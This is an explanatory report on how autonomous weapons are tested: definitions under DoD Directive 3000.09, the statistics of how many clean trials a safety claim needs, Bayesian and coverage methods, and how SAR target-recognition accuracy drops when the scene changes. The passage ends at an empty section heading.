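# Testing autonomous weapons: whether trials represent combat, and what to retest after updates

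## What autonomous weapons are and how weapons are tested

An autonomous weapon is one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Navies and armies have used such weapons for decades, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles. Newer designs use machine-learning software to recognise targets on the ground. Since no operator approves each attack, commanders have to decide in advance whether to trust the weapon, and they rely heavily on tests to do so.

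People disagree about how far tests can justify that trust, and this disagreement is part of the wider debate over whether to ban these weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out both positions. The United States government argued in a 2018 white paper that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations want a pre-emptive ban, partly because they doubt that the weapons can comply with the law of war. Both positions depend in part on predictions about how the weapons will behave in future battles.

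### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

States have not agreed on an international definition of autonomous weapons. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, defines them by whether the weapon or an operator picks the target. An autonomous weapon can pick its own targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has picked. The definition does not depend on how advanced the technology is, so it includes some quite old weapons.

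Phalanx is an autonomous weapon, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that American warships carry as a last defence against anti-ship missiles. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) fact file, the gun automatically detects, evaluates and tracks a threat, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed the target. An operator may watch and step in. The Department of Defense has a sub-category for weapons that let operators halt an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, but it still counts them as autonomous because they will fire if the operator does nothing.

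A fire-and-forget missile is semi-autonomous. A pilot chooses a particular ship and launches the missile, and the seeker, a sensor in its nose, guides it the rest of the way. Some of these missiles lock on only after launch, so the hardware doesn't guarantee that the seeker will settle on the right ship. The directive still classes them as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely that the chosen target is the only one within the seeker's reach when it activates. The classification therefore depends partly on how crews use the missile, because the seeker selects the target if they fire into a crowded strait without following those procedures.

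The directive also distinguishes between a group of targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and a class, such as any tank of a certain model. An operator can select a group but not a class, so a drone that searches an area for tanks of that model is autonomous, however carefully the operator drew the area's boundary.

Some weapons have both semi-automatic and automatic modes, and the Department of Defense treats them as autonomous. In an account published by CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, a psychologist who began working with the Patriot air-defence missile system in the late 1970s describes both modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer helped with engagements and the operator remained in the loop. Automatic mode was "a significant jump in capability". Test results from semi-automatic mode include the work of a person who may catch the machine's mistakes, so they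 are weak evidence of how the weapon will perform when that person is less involved.

There is also disagreement about what counts as part of the weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by CSIS, another Washington think tank, proposes that the definition should cover software that fuses sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs many drones at once, since such software can select and engage targets just as a munition can. If that is right, testing each drone alone would miss the part of the system that chooses the targets. The question is timely because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. According to CSIS, automatic target recognition is routine in Ukraine, but nobody has fielded a drone that plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds a target and chooses how to strike it, though Russia's V2U comes closest.

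### The usual course of testing

The manufacturer's engineers first test the seeker, the navigation unit and the software separately. To test an image-recognition model that looks for tanks, they might run it on thousands of labelled pictures and count how many tanks it misses and how many tractors it mistakes for tanks. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats such figures as measures of performance, which describe a component. Once engineers have built the component into a weapon, evaluators also need measures of effectiveness, which describe whether the whole system accomplishes its mission. Even if the model has excellent scores on pictures, the drone carrying it may arrive too late or fly too high to use it.

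Simulation comes next, or alongside. Testers can model everything in software, put real people at the controls of simulated equipment, or use real equipment in the open air. The guidebook recommends mixing the three, with more real equipment as the design matures. Testers can also try the autonomy software on a stand-in aircraft before risking the real one. The guidebook describes a progression from simulated physics models to cheap small drones and then to complex stand-ins such as the X-62A, a fighter aircraft adapted for research. Simulation lets testers repeat dangerous or rare situations many times at low cost. But it can miss real-world details, such as the glare or dust that confuses a real sensor, so the Pentagon requires checks on the simulation before anyone uses its results in a decision.

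Contractors and independent government teams run developmental tests to find faults while there is still time to change the design. In operational tests, typical users then operate the weapon in conditions meant to resemble combat, including an opponent who jams, deceives and adapts. In the United States the armed services conduct these tests. A separate Pentagon office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees the standards and approves the test plans for major programmes.

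Phalanx shows the sequence in its simplest form. According to the Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System* fact sheet, the gun went through operational tests aboard the USS Bigelow in 1977, exceeded its maintenance and reliability specifications, and entered production the following year. Patriot shows how the stages overlap in a weapon that keeps changing. DOT&E reported that a Patriot software release entered a limited user test, which is a small operational test, at White Sands in May 2012. The test ended in January 2013 with a regression test, which reruns earlier tests to see whether a change has broken anything. During the 2013 fiscal year, Patriot also took part in five flight tests and intercepted four ballistic missile targets and three cruise missile targets. These seven intercepts are useful evidence that the missile can hit its target, but they don't show how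 the system would distinguish friend from enemy in a crowded sky.

Testers are kept apart from developers partly because a developer's money and reputation depend on the weapon passing. People who built a machine also know how to get the best out of it, and may avoid its weak spots without noticing. DOT&E's *Annual Report FY 2003* recounts that Congress created the office in 1983. Federal law generally bars a contractor's employees from helping to conduct the operational test of their own major system.

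Autonomy makes it harder to keep testers separate from developers. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends involving testers from the time officials write the requirements, because engineers have to design an autonomous system so that testers can record what it sensed and why it acted. It also recommends replacing the old sequence of separate stages with overlapping, continuous testing. That seems sensible, but testers and developers then work together for years, so independence has to depend mostly on who judges the results and less on who collects them.

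*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates testing, evaluation and the decision to field a weapon, which people often confuse. Testing produces data under stated conditions. Evaluation judges the data against stated criteria. Someone outside the test organisation then usually decides whether to field the weapon, weighing that judgement against operational need, cost and schedule. In the United States, many autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials before fielding. A weapon with mediocre results may still be fielded because the alternative looks worse. Schedule pressure can also affect the tests themselves. In a June 2026 letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the Pentagon would manage the risks if its revised directive compressed testing (Gallego, 2026).

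After fielding a weapon, the armed services are supposed to keep collecting data and watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for more tests. This monitoring can reveal problems that no test range would have produced, but the first sign of a problem may be an attack on the wrong target.

### Three rules of the law of war

A weapon can work exactly as designed and still be used unlawfully, so reliability tests do not settle whether its use is lawful. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions states the three rules that matter most here, and its Article 36 also requires legal reviews of new weapons.

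Under the principle of distinction, attackers may aim only at military objectives, combatants, and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. For example, a crew may fire at a tank but not at the tractor in the next field.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Destroying a single supply truck would not normally justify bringing down the occupied apartment building beside it.

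Precautions in attack require those who plan or carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and limit harm to civilians. They must also call the attack off if it becomes clear that it would break the other rules. For example, if a school bus stops beside a bridge that a pilot is about to bomb, the pilot should wait for it to leave if they can.

Military testers more often work with a related idea, the unintended engagement. The Department of Defense defines it as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, including unacceptable levels of collateral damage. Unintended engagements overlap only partly with violations of the law. A malfunction that kills civilians is an unintended engagement but is not necessarily a violation by anyone, and a commander who deliberately sends a weapon against a hospital full of patients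 commits a crime even though the engagement was intended. The department aims to reduce the risk of unintended engagements to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job. It does not require zero risk, which only a weapon that never fires could achieve. Somebody therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable before a weapon can pass a test.

### From a test result to a claim about combat

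Every test relies on an inference from what happened on the range to what will happen in battle. Richard and colleagues explain that testers collect evidence from a particular version of a system, under particular conditions, at sampled points and with chosen measures, and that the evidence supports a claim about real use only as far as each of these four matches reality. Their paper covers AI agents that assist commanders and excludes simpler rule-based and machine-learning systems, so its conclusions about agents do not automatically apply to a homing drone. Its account of evidence does apply, because it does not depend on the kind of machine.

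A test of a drone that searches farmland for tanks represents combat only if the drone uses the same software, sensor and settings in both. The weather, terrain, jamming, crew training and enemy attempts to fool the drone also have to match.

Testers cannot try every combination of distance, light, angle and camouflage, so they try some and assume that the rest will turn out much the same. This assumption is usually safe for the flight of a shell. If a shell lands where predicted at two kilometres and at four, it will very probably do so at three. Testers cannot rely on the same reasoning for an image-recognition model, and the Department of Defense guidebook warns that "black box" components, whose inner workings testers cannot inspect, have unknown performance in situations that nobody has tried. Richard and colleagues note that testers need not list every possible behaviour in advance,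 but that the range of behaviour has to be bounded well enough for a sample to represent the whole. The sample also has to reflect the operational profile, meaning the mix of situations that the weapon will meet and how often each occurs, because a hundred flights over empty fields reveal little about how the weapon would perform over a road full of refugees.

Testers also have to choose measures that match the claim they are testing. Phalanx exceeded its specifications for maintenance and reliability in 1977. Those qualities matter to a navy, but a gun could exceed both specifications and still fire at a friendly aircraft. To test whether a weapon can distinguish targets from things it should not attack, testers have to put some of those things in front of it and count how often it attacks them.

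An assurance case sets out this reasoning in writing so that other people can challenge it. It consists of claims about the system, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claims. For the tank-hunting drone, a claim might be that it will not attack civilian vehicles on open farmland in daylight. The evidence might be picture tests, simulated missions and live flights over a range where testers have parked tanks among tractors and trucks. The argument would have to include reasons to believe that the vehicles, light and distances in the tests resemble those the drone will meet, and that the drone will fly with the same software that was tested.

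The guidebook advises developers to look for "defeaters", facts that would undermine the argument. For example, farmers near the front might start welding metal cages onto their tractors to protect them against drones, which makes the tractors look like armoured vehicles. The developers could test with caged tractors, limit the claim to places without them, or admit that they don't know whether the claim holds for them. Without a written argument, they might never notice the problem. Richard and colleagues regard the missing argument as the main danger, because a programme with clear claims and many test results can seem well assured even though nobody has examined whether the results support the claims.

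The guidebook concedes that assurance cases take time and money, become unwieldy for complex systems, and do not make it easy to judge how confident to be overall. A well-organised case can also rest on poor evidence. But the method shows which claim each piece of evidence is supposed to support, which tends to make the claims narrower, such as "will not attack civilian vehicles on open farmland in daylight" instead of "will comply with the law of war".

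Even a good argument from test results can stop holding after the tests are over, for two reasons. First, combat may differ from the test. A drone that passed in June may have to operate in snow in December, or the enemy may have learned to hide tanks under hay. Second, the weapon may have changed since the test, because its developers patched the navigation code or retrained the recognition model on new pictures. The first problem can lead to the second, since developers naturally respond to unexpected combat conditions by updating the weapon, and the earlier tests did not cover the updated version.

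## Statistical theory: how many trials a safety claim needs

Testers can run only a limited number of trials, which limits what they can claim even if combat closely resembles the test and nobody changes the weapon. Supporting a modest claim, such as a failure rate below 1 in 100, takes a manageable number of trials, but supporting a claim of a very low failure rate takes millions or more. The calculation also rests on assumptions that are hard to meet in war.

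### The zero-failure rule

Suppose testers fly the tank-hunting drone over a range with tractors parked among the tanks, and count a flight as a failure if the drone attacks a tractor. Let p be the probability of failure on any one flight, so the probability of a clean flight is 1 − p. If the flights are independent, meaning that one result does not affect the next, the probability of n clean flights in a row is (1 − p)^n.

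The testers want a run so long that a bad drone would probably not get through it. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, they need a drone with a rate of exactly p to have at most a 5% chance of a clean run. For any confidence level C, setting (1 − p)^n equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

With C = 0.95 and p = 0.01, the answer is 298.1, so the testers need 299 clean flights to claim a rate below 1 in 100. To claim a rate below 1 in 1,000, they need 2,995. At 95% confidence, dividing 3 by the target rate gives approximately the number of clean flights needed.

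Few live missile trials come near these numbers. Even if Patriot missed none of its targets in the 2013 flight tests, its seven intercepts support only the claim that it misses less than 35% of the time. A low failure rate can still mean many deaths. If just under 1 in 100 drones attacks a civilian vehicle, an army that launches 10,000 drones should expect nearly 100 such attacks.

The 95% means that a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of producing the clean record, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains. It is not the probability that the system is safe, which also depends on how likely the system was to be safe before testing.

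Each failure increases the number of flights testers need. To claim a failure rate below 1 in 100, they need 299 flights with no failures, 473 with one, or 628 with two. For a rate below 1 in 1,000, one failure raises the number from about 3,000 to about 4,700. Testers also have to decide in advance how many failures they will allow. If they plan to stop after 299 flights without a failure, but to continue to 473 if one fails, a drone that fails exactly 1 time in 100 has a 7.6% chance of passing, not 5%.

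A test that allows a failure can still be strict. A drone with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a tenth of the limit, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 flights. It would have a 92% chance of passing a test that allows one failure in 473 flights.

The number of trials needed also depends on what testers count as one trial. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) lists several ways to state a requirement, including failures per hour, failures per demand and the chance of completing a mission without failure. The choice matters a great deal for a searching drone. If it passes fifty tractors on each flight and wrongly attacks 1 in 1,000 of them, it has about a 5% chance of a wrongful attack per flight.

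Independence is often doubtful too. Suppose testers make thirty flights a day for ten days, always over the same field. If each day's light and weather entirely determine how the drone behaves, the 300 flights amount to ten trials, which support only a failure rate below 26%. Real flights fall between this case and full independence, but Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, point to earlier results in which small amounts of correlation significantly changed the conclusion. Doubts about independence can even make a perfect record less convincing than a slightly flawed one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds, in an example about self-driving cars, that some failures can allow confidence to keep growing towards certainty. This is probably because an unbroken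 run of successes might be one long streak, while a failure followed by more successes shows that streaks end.

### Situations that nobody tried

The zero-failure rule assumes that testers draw their trials from the operational profile, so that each kind of situation comes up as often in the test as in combat. Suppose instead that a share u of combat encounters is of a kind nobody tried, such as tractors with metal cages. The trials support a failure rate below p for the other encounters. They provide no information about the untried ones, where the drone might fail every time. Overall, then, the trials support only a failure rate below:

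(1 − u)p + u

With p = 0.01 and u = 0.05, the upper bound is 0.0595, so 299 clean flights support only a claim that the overall rate is below about 6%. Ten times as many flights of the same kind would lower the bound only to 5.1%, and no number of them could bring it below 5%. To claim an overall rate below 1 in 100 from 2,995 clean flights, testers would have to keep the untried share under about 0.9%.

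Assuming that the drone fails every time gives the worst case, which is usually too pessimistic. The developers may have good engineering reasons to think that it can cope with cages, but then the claim rests on those reasons rather than on the flights. The share u is also uncertain. Testers could estimate it by taking a random sample of recorded combat encounters and checking whether they had tried each kind. If a sample of 59 encounters included only kinds they had tried, they could claim with 95% confidence that u was below 5%. Such records may not exist for a new weapon in a new war.

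Random sampling does not work when an enemy looks for weak points, because the enemy can choose some of the software's inputs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), explain why software can have a failure rate even though it does not wear out and its faults are there from the start. Its failures look random because its surroundings supply the inputs, and some of those inputs happen to trigger a fault.

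Suppose the drone mistakes a tractor for a tank only when it sees a particular pattern of netting, which occurs by chance on 1 flight in 10,000. It would have about a 74% chance of completing 2,995 random flights without a failure. An enemy who discovers the pattern could drape netting with that pattern over tractors to waste the drones, or to provoke attacks on civilians and publicise them. The failure rate might rise from 1 in 10,000 to nearly every flight, and every drone with the same software would have the same weakness. Random trials show how often failures occur in the ordinary mix of situations, but they don't show how hard it would be for someone to find a situation that causes failure and repeat it.

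### Very low failure rates

The best-known results on the limits of testing come from civilian engineering, where the targets are far stricter. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, considered a system whose target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. At a constant failure rate, such a system fails on average once every ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

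Butler and Finelli then examined three shortcuts. One was to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, removing faults cut the failure probability per input from 98% to under 0.1%. But according to the fitted trend, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

Running the tests faster than real time shortens them only if the system, in use, receives inputs more slowly than they can be tested. If each test input takes a tenth of a second, a system that handles one input a day needs 1.3 years of testing, while one that handles ten a second needs the full 1.14 million years. A drone that processes video is much closer to the second case, at least if each frame counts as an input.

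The third shortcut is redundancy. If three separately written programs each fail on one input in a million and a vote decides the output, the system should fail on only about three inputs in a trillion. This assumes that the programs fail independently, which they often don't. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Similarly, two image-recognition models on a drone could both misidentify a caged tractor, especially if the developers trained them on similar pictures.

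Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion. An observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and sees t hours without a failure should give even odds that the system will run for another t hours without one. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of surviving the next 100 is 91%, but the chance of surviving the next 10,000 is 9%. For even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer has to watch for a billion hours or start with strong reasons for confidence. The calculation assumes a constant failure rate and tests that represent actual use.

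In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a 2011 look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini complained that others had wrongly read it as setting a fixed limit on how low a failure rate anyone could ever demonstrate. Faster computers had since made much longer simulated tests possible, and the main doubts had shifted to whether the simulation was faithful and whether the "test oracle", the means of judging each result right or wrong, was reliable. A weapon's oracle would have to determine whether each simulated person was a legitimate target, a question on which even lawyers can disagree.

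The best-known calculation for a machine that deals with the open world is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report on self-driving cars by Kalra and Paddock. It starts from the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Under the zero-failure rule, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The same fleet would need 11 billion miles and about 500 years to show that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting that difference if it exists.

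Those numbers assume that the death rate is constant and the human rate is known exactly. They also depend on how rare the failure is. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 1.6 million miles without a reported crash, or about a month of driving for the same fleet, would be enough to show that the cars' rate of reported crashes was no higher than the human rate.

In a mailing-list exchange in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) objected to the calculation's assumption of 100 cars. Another of the report's results requires 8.8 billion miles and 400 years of driving, but he calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover that distance in 14 years. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, used crash statistics from several countries and concluded that typically only millions of miles are necessary, though his figure for Sweden was 1.9 billion because its roads are already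 so safe. Strigini defended the reasoning in the same exchange as Jones. He agreed that conditions never stay constant, but argued that a claim that fails under the most favourable assumptions is certainly too optimistic.

Jones is right that a larger fleet saves time, but it doesn't reduce the number of miles needed, and a fleet of 100,000 cars is already in general use. An armed force could gather evidence about autonomous weapons just as quickly by fielding thousands of them, but civilians in the war zone would bear the risk of the test.

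Developers can still usefully test autonomous weapons despite these results. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, partly because forces need sophisticated technology to survive the enemy. Supporting a claim of 1 failure in 1,000 flights takes about 3,000 flights without a failure, which is expensive but possible for a cheap drone. A weapon that examines many people and vehicles, however, needs a very low failure rate. If 10,000 drones each pass 1,000 civilian vehicles, even a failure rate of one in a million per vehicle would mean about ten wrongful attacks. Demonstrating that rate would take about three million encounters without a failure. Developers can't stage that many live encounters, although they can easily show a model that many pictures.

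### Using what is known before the trials

Before testing a weapon, developers usually have some reason to think it works, and Bayesian methods take this into account. The assessor first states how probable each possible failure rate is (the prior), then updates these probabilities as results come in. But hardly anyone can justify a complete prior, and when failures are rare, the invented parts of it may affect the answer more than the data do.

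Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a prior belief they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000". Of all the priors that fit this statement, the method uses the one least favorable to the system. If the test produces no failures, that prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% just above the rate that the assessor hopes to rule out.

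For the drone, an assessor with that 90% confidence would need 76 clean flights to be 95% sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. One who began with 50% confidence would need 296, about the same as under the zero-failure rule, and one who began with 10% would need 517. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. With 90% prior confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, 69 million fatality-free miles are enough to show that it is at least as safe as a human. With 10% confidence it takes 476 million, compared with 275 million in the RAND calculation.

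A single failure can cancel the reduction in testing that prior confidence allows. For a stricter target, Zhao and colleagues calculated that one death would raise the requirement to 3.9 billion miles even with 90% prior confidence, compared with 1.15 billion for an ordinary Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely. Salako and Muhammad show that a vague prior can also increase the testing required. They calculate how many demands a system must handle without failure before an assessor can be about 99% sure that it will handle the next 46. The ordinary calculation requires 4,602, or 9,229 in total if one fails. An assessor who specifies only the probabilities that the failure rate lies in each of three broad ranges needs 46,861, or 52,320 after one failure. With some priors, no amount of failure-free operation is enough once a failure has occurred.

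The argument therefore depends on where the prior confidence comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest it could come from a simple safety system, separate from the machine-learning software, that engineers can verify by conventional means. A drone might have a timer that disarms it or a device that keeps it inside a boundary. Both are valuable, but neither prevents the drone from mistaking a tractor for a tank inside the boundary. A developer's track record offers only a little support. By a formula that Littlewood and Strigini use, four successes in four earlier projects justify about 83% confidence in the fifth, and only if the fifth resembles the others.

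The method also helps in thinking about the move from the test range to battle. Zhao and colleagues imagine a car that has driven 69 million clean miles in one city and is moving to another. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs no more testing. At 99% confidence, it needs another 19 million clean miles there. At 80%, it needs 170 million, more than the first city required, because the strong prior confidence applied only to the first city. The same calculation works for a new version of the software. It is hard to see how anyone could be 99% confident that a drone will fail no more often in battle than on the range, since in battle the enemy is trying to make it fail.

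### Choosing trials instead of sampling them

Testers can also learn more from each trial by running a designed experiment, in which they vary several conditions at once according to a plan that lets them separate the effects. They might fly half the missions with jamming and half without, and balance lighting and terrain across both halves, so that each flight provides information about all three conditions. The Department of Defense guidebook includes such techniques among its methods. They work best for measurements that vary from flight to flight, such as the distance at which the drone recognises a tank. If testers record only whether the drone attacked a tractor, and it never did, they have no differences to analyse. They then have to assume that a measurement they can analyse, such as recognition distance, would get worse before the drone started attacking tractors.

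Combinatorial testing uses the same idea to look for faults. Suppose testers vary the vehicle (tank, tractor or truck), the light (noon, dusk or night), the ground (dry or snowy) and jamming (on or off), which gives 36 combinations. A plan called a covering array can fit every pair of settings, such as tractor with snow or dusk with jamming, into nine flights. Covering every set of three settings takes 18 flights. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) works through an example of the same size but excludes two of the 36 combinations as invalid. It also discusses how to order the tests, which matters when the budget may not cover them all.

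If all nine flights are clean, testers have seen no failure from any pair of settings on their list. Unlike 299 random flights, the nine do not show how often the drone will fail in combat, because testers did not choose them in proportion to how often each situation occurs. Testers also have to assume that failures arise from one or two conditions at a time, that a fault appears whenever those conditions occur together, and that the list contains the conditions that matter. If the list omits cages on tractors, for example, the flights can cover every listed pair without including a cage.

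*M$^3$-Test* (2026), a study of AI models that answer questions about pictures, points out that what a covering array guarantees depends on how testers divide their variations into factors. It judges a reduced set of tests by the failures those tests expose, partly because earlier research found that tests could exercise more of a neural network without getting better at finding defects. *WM-Cov* (2026) proposes a score for simulated driving tests that combines the share of categories covered, such as types of interaction and levels of risk, with the share of pairs covered. Such a score can reveal gaps, but testers can raise it by choosing broader categories. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) concludes that there are no meaningful coverage criteria for choosing among the enormous number of driving situations.

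Testers can also search for failures directly. They might use software to generate thousands of difficult scenes in simulation, keep those in which the drone nearly fires at a tractor, and alter them until it does. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) uses AI to produce such unusual scenarios as evidence for a safety argument. The Department of Defense guidebook lists adversarial testing and automated searches near the boundaries of a system's abilities. A single attack on a tractor would disprove a claim that the drone never attacks them, and a search may find one much sooner than random flights would.

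A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret. Machine-learning software that copes with the hardest cases does not always cope with easier ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) ranked tests by how critical they were and found that five of eight open autopilots violated the assumption on which searches for critical tests rely. It also found that passing a test from one starting state does not guarantee passing from the states the vehicle goes through during that test.

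Still, a deliberate search is the method closest to what an enemy does. If skilled attackers with a copy of the drone fail to fool it in six months, an enemy with similar skill and resources would probably struggle too. This claim is about the effort needed to defeat the weapon and cannot be converted into a failure rate. It also goes out of date if the enemy captures a drone or has more time.

None of these methods gives a clear stopping point. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several self-driving-car companies, found that engineers decide when they have tested enough by combining requirements, measurements, benchmarks and their own judgement. One participant said it was hard to say how much road data would show that a system was mature. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic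 testing at its strictest level, but acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

### Narrowing the claim

The remaining option is to make a narrower safety claim. Engineers of self-driving cars specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system must work properly, such as place, weather, time of day and traffic. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that nobody can list every conceivable driving situation, even though the domain has boundaries. It proposes modelling the domain with probabilities, which would make the domain more like an operational profile.

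For the drone, testers could add a marked area and a thirty-minute limit to the earlier claim about open farmland in daylight. The narrower claim excludes villages, night and snow, which reduces the untried share u, and it can make a modest target acceptable. For vehicles in restricted industrial or agricultural settings, Zhao and colleagues calculated that fewer than 1,000 miles without a failure would support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 miles, if testers were already 90% confident that the rate was ten times lower. The zero-failure rule would require about 3,000 miles.

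These limits make the weapon less useful, and commanders may be tempted to use it outside them when they need it most. Someone also has to enforce the limits. A timer and a satellite-navigation boundary can enforce some of them, though jamming may defeat the boundary, and no simple device can detect whether a column of refugees has entered the fields. If the drone meets conditions outside the claim on 2% of its flights and attacks anyway, the formula for untried situations applies again. With u = 0.02, 299 clean flights inside the limits support only a claim that the overall failure rate is below about 3%.

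## Laboratory and simulation tests: what happens when conditions change

The formula for untried situations assumes that the drone fails every time it meets one. Laboratory tests can replace that assumption with a measurement. Researchers change a condition, such as the angle of the sensor, and count how many more mistakes the software makes. In published experiments on recognising vehicles, accuracy often falls sharply, and a few results come close to the constant failure that the formula assumes. Software that flies an aircraft has had fewer problems moving from simulation to reality, although engineers rewrote a lot of code to get it there.

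### Scoring a model on held-out data

To test an image-recognition model, developers collect pictures, label each one with the right answer and divide them into two sets. They train the model on one set and hold out the other. Accuracy is the share of held-out pictures the model labels correctly. A model that had only memorised its training pictures would do badly on the held-out ones, so a good score shows that it has learned something more general.

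Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, so weapon testers need separate counts of missed targets and false targets. Suppose the held-out set has 100 tanks and 900 tractors. A model that labels every vehicle a tractor is 90% accurate but misses every tank. A model that labels every tank correctly but mistakes 100 tractors for tanks has the same accuracy, and half the vehicles it would attack are tractors.

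A bigger problem is that the held-out pictures usually come from the same collection as the training pictures. If a team photographs vehicles in one field in July and splits the pictures at random, the held-out set has the same field, summer light and camera, along with near-copies of training pictures taken from a slightly different angle. A score of 99% is then weak evidence of how well the model will do in January, with another camera, or in a country with different tractors. Engineers call such a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it meets in use a distribution shift. Following Pentagon rules to keep test data independent of training data doesn't help if both come from the same season.

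### Vehicles and the ground around them

Tests on radar images are a well-documented case of a misleading score. Synthetic aperture radar makes a picture of the ground from echoes that an aircraft collects as it moves, and it works at night and in any weather. In the 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) produced a public set of these images called MSTAR, which covers ten types of military vehicle. Researchers normally train a model on images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees and test it on images taken at 15 degrees. Modern networks classify about 99% of the test images correctly.

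*SAIPAS* (2025) notes that all the MSTAR images of a given vehicle type show the same physical scene from different directions. A network can therefore learn the patch of ground around the T-72 tank instead of the tank. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) tested this by blanking out the middle of every image, leaving only a thin frame of ground, and then training and testing a modern network on the frames. The network still identified the correct vehicle type 73.3% of the time, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

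Researchers have known about the problem since 2004. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) attribute it to regularities in the ground's texture and in the vehicle's brightness relative to the ground.

The vehicles do contain enough information to identify them. When Shaya showed the network only a square around the vehicle, in both training and testing, it scored 98.5%. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2023) reports that recognition improved when the network was trained on the vehicle alone. But a network trained in the usual way doesn't necessarily use that information. In an earlier experiment that Shaya describes, Belloni and colleagues trained a network on whole images and then removed the ground from the test images. Accuracy fell from 98%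 to 33%, almost as low as the 27% they got by masking the vehicle instead. A high score on the standard test therefore doesn't show whether a network is relying on the vehicle or on the ground around it.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, set out to make a harder test. Their dataset covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of surroundings, at four angles and in two radar bands, and it often places the vehicle off-centre. Shaya ran the same checks on it:

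| What the network saw | MSTAR, standard test | ATRNet-STAR, standard test | ATRNet-STAR, new surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Only the ground outside a square | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Only a square around the vehicle | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The standard ATRNet-STAR test splits the images at random, so it has the same weakness as the July field. For the last column, Shaya used a split that the dataset provides for testing changes of scene. The network trained on images from sandstone and bare soil, and scored 96.8% on held-out images from those scenes. It was then tested on images from factories, towns and woodland.

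Hiding the ground raised accuracy in the new surroundings by eight points, so the ground had been causing some of the errors. But that recovers only a small part of the 74-point loss. One reason may be that the typical vehicle fills less than a third of the square, which left a lot of ground visible. The vehicles' own echoes may also have changed, and the images from bare soil covered only 11 of the 40 types. The experiment measures how much accuracy can fall when the scene changes, but it does not isolate the cause.

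A network trained on more radar images did no better. SARATR-X, which its developers first trained on about 180,000 radar images, matched the other network on the standard tests. It was four to six percentage points more accurate than the other network on images showing only the ground, and its accuracy in the new surroundings was 16.8%. The standard scores alone would not have shown that SARATR-X relied more on the background.

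### Angles, seasons and missing vehicles

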